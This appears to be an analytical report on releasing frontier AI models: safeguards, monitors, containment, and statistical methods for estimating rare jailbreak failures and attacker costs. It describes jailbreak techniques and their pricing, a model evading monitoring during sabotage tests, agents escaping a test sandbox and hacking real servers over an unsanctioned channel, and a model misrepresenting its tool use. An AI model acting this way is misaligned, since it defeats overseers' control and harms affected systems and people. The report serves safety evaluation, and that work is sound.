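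In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. The UK's AI Security Institute did try, and made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing, which Anthropic disclosed when it launched the model. So Anthropic released the model expecting that somebody would eventually get past its safeguards. It relied partly on catching that person, and it keeps customer data for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests.

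Government evaluators and FAR.AI had already attacked various versions of the classifier system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes. After the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak, Anthropic said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Such tests are valuable because attackers face all the protections together, so the results reflect any weakness the layers share.

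### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI prepared for Astra's release by adding protections and limiting access. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it committed to isolated testing environments, tighter network access and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. After the Hugging Face incident, it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 1 September it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

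The release began two days later with a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A rollout staged over days gives a company little time to find a failure as rare as the one the tester found. The limits on cyber functions mattered more. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test requests to write a program demonstrating a software flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent.

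OpenAI applies several safeguards to ordinary use of Astra. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer in risky areas while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. Another system scans every conversation for dangerous topics and sends suspicious conversations to a slower model that can block the response. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can ban it, restrict what it can use, or make the model refuse a wider range of its requests.

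Before launch, OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them, kept testing those protections and released the model. Its situation was close to the hypothetical company's, although OpenAI had weeks to prepare and hasn't published how often the jailbreaks worked.

For failures that involve no attacker, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools through the services the monitor covers. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. Because it runs alongside the agent, some harm may occur before it intervenes, and for some programming requests it can raise an alert but can't stop the work. OpenAI warned customers to expect interruptions to legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks with no obvious connection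 to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task running through another company's software will stop.

Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it treats the model's good behaviour as the main protection and the monitor as a backup. That order of priority is reasonable, but the backup is weaker for Astra than it was for Sol.

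### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and has a suitable computer could run the tester's prompt 7,500 times in private, and the developer would have no account to suspend.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found a related problem in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak posted publicly for the previous version worked unchanged on every harmful request they tried. They tested the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add a classifier. It can't add one to copies people have already downloaded, so a failure in those copies is permanent.

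A developer could offer the model online for several months before publishing the weights, and use the time to find and remove failures. That would help, but publication would still be irreversible. Supporters of open weights can't promise to contain a known failure after publication, though they may be able to argue that publishing the weights adds little risk to what is already available. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would also escape the company's controls, so a company that relies on containment has to protect the weights too. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved versions partly for this reason.

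### Exposure inside the company

Advocates of containment can also point out that a model can still cause harm if its developer withholds it. Staff go on testing it, training it and using it for their own work, often with fewer safeguards than customers would have.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers to measure the most its models could do (OpenAI, 2026). The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out through unknown flaws in a shared software service. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned "message board" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and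 collaboration*).

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

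The incident weakens the case for simply delaying a launch, but it is also evidence against containment, because the isolated test environment, a containment measure, failed. Monitoring failed too, partly because people didn't act on it. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI replies that it hadn't applied its full protections. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, and that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Those conclusions come from tests OpenAI ran afterwards, and it had improved its monitoring based on the investigation. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

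OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

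The risk of keeping the model in-house depends on the kind of failure. Few of the hypothetical company's employees are likely to want help with a mass-casualty attack, so delaying release would remove nearly all the danger from the tester's prompt. Delay would reduce the risk from an agent that sometimes exceeds its instructions much less, because the company's staff may be giving that agent more access than any customer would.

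## Reproducing the failure and measuring how easy it is to trigger

Under all four views, the company's decision rests on one tester's count of 4 failures in 10,000 tries. The team needs to know whether the failure is real, how often it happens, and how much an attacker would have to spend to trigger it. The team can do most of that work in four days.

### Repeating the result

The team should first preserve the exact version of the model the red teamer tested. Developers may still be replacing versions shortly before a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a new version may behave differently. The team should also save the settings, the company's standing instructions to the model, the tools the model could use, and the logs of all 10,000 tries, including the 9,996 unsuccessful ones, which are needed to calculate how often the failure occurs. Settings that look minor can change the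 result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full technical report on FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recorded how much reasoning each model did before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

Next, the team reruns the exact prompts that triggered the failure thousands of times each, because a rare failure might not appear in a hundred reruns. The reruns also show whether the failures are concentrated in a few wordings. Suppose the tester tried 100 wordings 100 times each and all four failures came from one of them. That wording would have a measured failure rate of 4 per cent, and an attacker using it would need about 74 tries for a 95 per cent chance of success, instead of 7,500.

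The team then repeats the runs with the safeguards off, to see what the model does alone, and with them on, to see what a customer would get. The runs with safeguards on also need many tries, because FAR.AI found that a company's filter might block a request on one run and let it through on the next. With no jailbreak, the filter on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 80.6 per cent of the attempts in one set of biological requests, while Claude Fable 5's stopped all of them. Sol itself refused the requests that got past its filter. The team can save time by giving the four dangerous answers directly to the classifier that checks outputs.

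The next step is to vary the prompt's wording, because this can greatly change the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The new versions generally meant the same as the originals, but some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the small open model Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A prompt that triggers the failure 4 times in 10,000 could therefore have a close paraphrase that triggers it one time in five.

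A second team should then repeat the test from the written record alone. It needs about as many tries as the first tester made to have a good chance of seeing the failure. It should also judge the answers without knowing how anyone else judged them. FAR.AI had reviewers relabel 84 responses on which its automated grader and a human had disagreed, without telling them either verdict. The reviewers reversed the original human label 18 times.

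Finally, a specialist in the relevant weapons has to judge whether the answers are actually dangerous. FAR.AI's labelers were red-teamers, not weapons specialists, and they checked whether an answer was specific and usable but not whether it was correct. Convincing instructions may not work, but the team can't count on that. Some earlier research found that jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. The specialist can start reading the four saved answers on the first day, without waiting for the other steps.

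### What 10,000 tries can establish

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the tester's result runs from about 1 to 10 failures per 10,000. The tester would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing four or more failures if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval (1.1 per 10,000), and the same chance of seeing four or fewer if it were at the top (10.2 per 10,000).

If the specialist decides that only one of the four answers would work, the estimate falls to 1 in 10,000, but the interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The team still couldn't rule out a rate above the original estimate of 1 in 2,500.

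More tries narrow the interval slowly. To know the rate to within about 20 per cent, the team needs around 100 failures, which would take 250,000 tries. At an assumed two cents a try, that would cost $5,000, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a launch.

A test that produces no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after n tries without a failure is therefore about 3/n. If the second team made 1,000 tries and saw no failures, the upper bound would be about 3 in 1,000, more than seven times the first tester's estimate.

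If the team made 10,000 tries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000. There is only a 2 per cent chance of that result if the true rate is 4 in 10,000, so the team should look for a difference between the two set-ups before concluding that the failure is gone. A true rate near the bottom of the first tester's interval would also explain the result. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million tries without a failure, which would cost $60,000.

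For very small samples, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the classifier blocks all four saved answers, it could still miss up to 53 per cent of answers like them.

The tester's choice of wordings adds more uncertainty. If she used 100, she learns a lot about those wordings from her 10,000 tries but much less about all the others. If one of the 100 triggers the failure, the share of all wordings that would trigger it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18.

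### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

Few testers would read 250,000 answers themselves, so they usually have an automated grader, often another language model, decide which ones are harmful. FAR.AI's grader combined three checks and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the response passed all of them. On 600 responses labelled by humans, it wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. That is accurate enough to identify attacks that work most of the time.

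The grader would be nearly useless for counting the failures in the example. Among 10,000 answers, it would wrongly flag about 230 harmless ones and catch three of the four dangerous ones. The raw failure rate would be 2.3 per cent, nearly 60 times the true rate. The grader's error rate might be lower when almost every answer is a plain refusal. On two models that rarely complied, FAR.AI's grader wrongly flagged 2 of 200 harmless responses. Even that 1 per cent rate would produce about 100 false alarms in the example.

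Content moderators have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to banned material. If 1 view in 1,000 is a violation and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless view in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. For most flags to be correct in the earlier example, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 2,500 harmless answers. By the 3/n rule, showing that it was this accurate would require people to check about 7,500 harmless answers and find no false alarms, while FAR.AI's sample had 354.

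Statisticians have a standard correction for a grader's errors:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless answers the grader wrongly flags and r is the share of harmful ones it catches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both on a set of answers that people have labelled. In the example, the grader flags about 2.33 per cent of answers. With f at 2.3 per cent and r at 76.4 per cent, the formula correctly returns 0.0004. But if the team had measured f as 2.2 per cent, it would get a rate more than four times too high, and at 2.4 per cent it would get a negative number. FAR.AI's 95 per cent interval for f runs from 1.1 to 4.4 per cent, so the correction can't recover a rate this small. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much. It reports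 the corrected rate only as a check on its main results.

Having people read every flagged answer works better. In the example there would be about 233, which a few specialists could read in a day or two. Similarly, Pinterest responds to a sudden rise in its measured rate by sending the flagged items that most affect the result to experts before it accepts the increase as real.

Reading the flagged answers won't reveal the ones the grader missed. FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge caught only about a fifth of the errors made by AI agents that handle transactions. With a judge like that, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean tries is about 15/n instead of 3/n. A team that gets a clean result should therefore mix some known dangerous answers in with the others and see how many the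 grader finds.

### Estimating a rare rate with fewer tries

A budget of $5,000 is affordable for one wording but not for each of several hundred. Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method after showing how much testing a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached 63.9 per cent, so the two models would have looked equally safe in a one-answer test.

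Grader errors could explain some of that rise. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the requests would get at least one false flag. But the same grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 per cent of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. Unless it was much less accurate on Llama's answers, most of Llama's rise was probably real.

The cheaper method is importance sampling, which statisticians have long used for rare events. It has four steps:

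1. Make a version of the model that fails much more often. Angell and colleagues did this by adjusting the model's internal activity so that it refused less.
2. Sample answers from the altered version and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to produce gets a weight of 0.001.
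4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

If the altered version gives 500 harmful answers in 1,000 tries, and their average weight is 0.0008, the estimated rate for the original model is 500 × 0.0008 / 1,000, or 0.0004. The team has 500 failures to work from, whereas 1,000 tries on the original model would probably have produced none.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This made it practical to study all 7,725 rewordings, which would have taken about 77 million samples if each were tested with 10,000 ordinary ones.

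The method works well only if the altered version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original can fail in a way that the altered version rarely does, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The lowest estimates are also hard to verify. The paper estimates one request's rate at about 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by ordinary sampling. The high rates for the worst rewordings are more reliable, because ordinary sampling confirmed that those rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the hypothetical company has but most outside evaluators don't.

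Newer methods address some of these limits. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They pause many partly written answers at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the rest. At each pause they adjust how much each answer counts, so that the final estimate is still correct on average. The same samples can be reused if the definition of a failure changes, which would help a team whose specialist narrows what counts as dangerous. But the method still uses the model's internal activity to choose which answers to copy.

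*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains an altered version of the model to produce the failure and can estimate rates as low as 1 in a billion. For some events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it used over 800 times less computing power than ordinary sampling. However, the tests covered only two small models and mostly measured whether a particular word would appear, which is much easier to define than dangerous help. Training the altered version also takes computing power. For one event with a rate of about 1 in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much as ordinary sampling, so it would be a poor choice for the tester's prompt.

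Outside evaluators often have to work through a company's public interface. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers them a way to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour, tested on extremely long and repetitive answers. The method starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the tenth that produce the longest answers, generates variations on those, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three rounds each kept a tenth, and 23 per cent of the last group passed the target length. This gives a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 2 in 10,000, from 3,700 tries. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was about 1 in 76, from 1,900 tries.

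Those figures don't show how often customers would see such answers, because Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts artificially. With open models, changing how they generated the prompts altered some estimates by up to a hundredfold. A safety filter also affected the test by blocking 73 per cent of the starting prompts for Sonnet. The method would also be hard to apply to the tester's prompt. It can always keep the longest tenth of answers because length increases gradually, but when 9,996 answers are all equally useless, testers can't tell which prompts came closest to causing the failure.

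### What a success costs an attacker

At two cents a try, someone who has the tester's prompt would spend $50 on average to get the dangerous help once. A 95 per cent chance of getting it would take 7,500 tries and cost $150. Across the confidence interval for the failure rate, that cost ranges from about $60 to $550. A low failure rate per try is therefore weak protection against anyone who can automate the attempts.

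These figures assume that the attacker can recognize a good answer. Someone who sorted 7,500 answers with a grader like FAR.AI's would still have to read about 170 false alarms along with two or three real successes. The $150 also leaves out the days of skilled work spent finding the prompt and the trouble of getting around any limit on tries per account.

In its July 2026 comparison, FAR.AI priced universal jailbreaks, a more powerful kind of success that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The test used 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, FAR.AI tried each attack on a few requests first and ran the full set only on attacks that did well.

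| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from the 3/n rule. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

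Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's attacks. A skilled attacker might therefore spend much less than $58 on queries, though FAR.AI's estimate doesn't include the value of the expert's time.

The cost of a jailbreak also depended on the field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts it at $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards, averaged over all the jailbreaks FAR.AI found, including near-duplicates. For an attacker who wants one jailbreak and pays to confirm that it works reliably, the estimate is $206. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so the lower bound on cost was $14,200 even for the weaker two.

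FAR.AI cautions that its prices assume the attacker already has its software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. It also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which can succeed against stronger safeguards but cost more to run. Its grader missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, so it may have undercounted them.

The tester's failure gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak does, although $150 looks alarmingly cheap by these figures. Once someone has a universal jailbreak for Grok, each further answer costs little more than the query. With the tester's prompt, every success costs another $50 on average, so 20 good answers would cost about $1,000. That difference gives no protection against someone who needs only one answer.

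## Forecasting how many failures a launch would produce

If the public makes 5,000 tries a month and each has a 4 in 10,000 chance of getting the help, the hypothetical company should expect 2 successes in the first month. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9996^5000, or about 86 per cent, and the chance of five or more is about 5 per cent.

Those figures change a good deal across the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate, which comes from the tester's 10,000 tries:

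| Failures per 10,000 tries | Expected successes in a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Expected successes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (bottom of the interval) | 0.55 | 42% | 6.6 |
| 4 (the tester's result) | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| 10.2 (top of the interval) | 5.1 | 99.4% | 61 |

Even at the bottom of the interval, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 99.9 per cent. A more precise estimate of the failure rate would change how many successes the company expects, but it should still expect at least one.

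The estimate of 5,000 tries a month is less certain than the failure rate, because the public hasn't used the new model yet. If the number of tries could be between 1,000 and 25,000 a month, the forecast ranges from 0.11 to about 26 successes a month.

The 86 per cent also depends on every try having the same chance of success. Suppose instead that each month 50 people each pick one of 100 wordings and try it 100 times, and that only one wording ever works, succeeding on 4 per cent of tries. The average is still 2 successes a month, but the chance of any success falls to about 39 per cent, because in most months nobody picks the right wording. A person who picks it gets about four usable answers.

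### What exposure includes besides the number of tries

The risk of harm depends partly on who is trying. Suppose 500 people make the 5,000 tries, and five of them want to hurt someone and try 200 times each. Those five people, 1 per cent of the total, make a fifth of the tries. Together they can expect 0.4 successes a month and have a 33 per cent chance of at least one. The other 1.6 expected successes go to people who are testing the model or just curious.

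The tools and systems a model can reach determine how far one failure spreads. The office agent from the earlier example wrongly deletes files about 50 times in ten million sessions. If it can access only its user's own files, about 50 people lose files. If it works on drives that 200 colleagues share, the same 50 failures could affect 10,000 people.

The expected number of successes also grows the longer the failure goes unfixed. If the company launched with the tester's prompt still working and fixed it within a week, it should expect about 0.5 successes, with a 37 per cent chance of at least one. If the fix took three months, it should expect six, and at least one would be almost certain. For a failure that nobody has found yet, the company has to add the time it takes to notice the failure to the time it takes to fix it.

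### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

The calculation so far works only for a type of prompt the team already knows about. The public will also write prompts that no tester tried, and some of them may be much more likely to cause the failure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to use several hundred test prompts to forecast how likely the worst of tens of thousands would be to cause a failure.

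The forecasting method relies on each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. This probability shows how close a prompt is to causing a failure, so a team can learn even from prompts that have never visibly caused one.

A few prompts usually account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the last has 1 in 10. If somebody sends each prompt once, the expected number of failures is about 0.1, and 99 per cent of that comes from the one bad prompt. A team that tested 100 of the prompts at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

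Jones and colleagues therefore concentrate on the highest probabilities:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the share that matters for the launch, such as 1 in 100,000 if the public will send 100,000 prompts.
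5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

In a made-up example, a team tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10^−6) and the highest is 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). These mark roughly the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000 prompts, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The team should then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the failure about 1 time in 60, although none of its test prompts did so more than 1 time in 10,000.

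The same line also gives a forecast of the share of prompts that will produce the failure more often than some threshold, such as half the time. Another forecast from it is the chance of at least one failure if people send every prompt once.

### Why the line should be straight

The reason comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values approximately follows one of three distributions, whatever distribution the individual values have. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to one of the three, the Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel-distributed value exceeds x is

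S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the distribution's position and β its spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and for any tiny number ε, 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε. So S(x) is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

which is a straight line in x. Individual scores have the same kind of tail. The chance that the highest of n scores exceeds a large x is about n times the chance that any one of them does, and multiplying by n only moves the line up by log n.

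Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel distribution by analogy with training language models. As developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. That error is the negative logarithm of a probability, which is why the score contains two logarithms. Drawing more prompts and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but it still has to be tested on real prompts.

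### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, the harmful behaviour was giving information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before they were trained to be assistants. To save money, the team mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which it could calculate without sampling any answers.

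When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The team's method fitted a line to the top ten scores, while the comparison method fitted a bell curve to all of them. Across a range of test sizes, the team's method underestimated the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a launch look safer than it is.

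Some of the line's errors were very large, and its average error across the same range of sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve. The line did better with more test prompts. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic, because the team sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful information. In that test, the method was right 75 per cent of the time when forecasting whether any prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

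All these models date from 2024, and the forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. A popular chatbot receives billions of prompts, so its developer would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

Later work has given mixed results. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge of harmfulness instead of a fixed sentence. They could reliably forecast from 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests how dangerous the worst of the other 70 per cent would be. But they divided the requests at random, so both groups contained the same kinds of request.

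Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried Jones and colleagues' method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, a forecast based on 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

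Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a test set can lack a rare kind of prompt that the public will send. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 will probably include none. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, so the line through them contains no information about the rare kind. They propose training the model until its worst failures fall near the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They have tried it only on small models, and warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

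### Replaying old conversations with the new model

A developer with an earlier product already has a large supply of realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
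2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have automated graders label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. After the launch, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

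OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results, and made the others in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

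Across three of the launches, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will rank them roughly correctly and so produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

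Williams and colleagues made that comparison themselves, using a different measure. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful. A company can't tell beforehand which behaviours will change that much, so it has reason to run the simulation even if the old rates often turn out to be good enough.

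The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate was 11, so the simulation had predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common.

To find the cause of the error, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay conditions. These conditions caused most of the error. The team suspects it had generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch it has since corrected. If the replay conditions had matched the real ones perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been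 a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming the search catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

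### Applying both methods to the tester's prompt

Suppose the hypothetical company's customers send 100 million messages a month, including the 5,000 tries. Two successes would then be a rate of 1 in 50 million messages, 250 times rarer than the lowest rate OpenAI expects to measure. A replay of a million messages would include about 50 tries like the tester's and have a 2 per cent chance of producing even one success. Finding nothing in the replay would therefore give the team no reason to doubt her result.

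The old conversations would be more useful for estimating the number of tries. If the team found 50 such requests in a million messages, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 3,700 to 6,600 tries a month. That is much narrower than a guess of 1,000 to 25,000, but it holds only if people ask the new model for the same things they asked the old one.

The team could use Jones and colleagues' method to forecast how often the most effective wording would cause the failure once the public has tried 5,000 wordings. It might test 500 wordings and extrapolate by a factor of ten, well within the range that Jones and colleagues checked. Importance sampling would take about 500 samples per wording, or 250,000 in total, which would cost $5,000 at two cents each. If the forecast for the most effective wording were 1 in 10, an attacker who found it would need ten tries on average instead of 2,500.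 The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the team's 500 wordings resemble the ones attackers will write.

### Attackers who adapt and share

Attackers have a strong incentive to write prompts the company hasn't tested. A persistent attacker changes the next message in response to each refusal. In a replay, the user's messages stay the same no matter how the new model answers, and OpenAI grades only one new reply per conversation. Someone who gave up on the old model after three refusals might have kept going if the new one had started to comply.

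Many attackers may not be in the sample. OpenAI replays conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats and customers who reach the model through their own software. Someone planning an attack might well opt out of data sharing or use a temporary chat, and someone who wanted to run a prompt 7,500 times would probably write software to do it.

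Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt and that test prompts and real ones come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum show how much the second assumption can matter in an experiment where a small model had to keep a password secret. When they forecast from only the mildest kind of attack and checked the forecast against the stronger kinds, the squared error more than quadrupled.

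A forecast that was right at first can become wrong if someone shares a prompt that works. Suppose the first month's 5,000 tries produce two successes, as expected, and one of them comes from a wording that works 4 per cent of the time. The person who found it posts it on a forum. If people make 2,000 extra tries with that wording the next month, they will get about 80 more successes, so the total number of successes will rise about 40-fold while the number of tries rises by 40 per cent.

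The company can still plan for this by making a separate forecast for each situation. It would expect 2 successes a month if no effective wording spreads, and about 82 if one does. Blocking the posted wording after a week would reduce the additional 80 to about 19, or to somewhat more than 19 if most people tried it in the first few days. But the company has to guess how likely a posting is, because it can't estimate that probability from past traffic.

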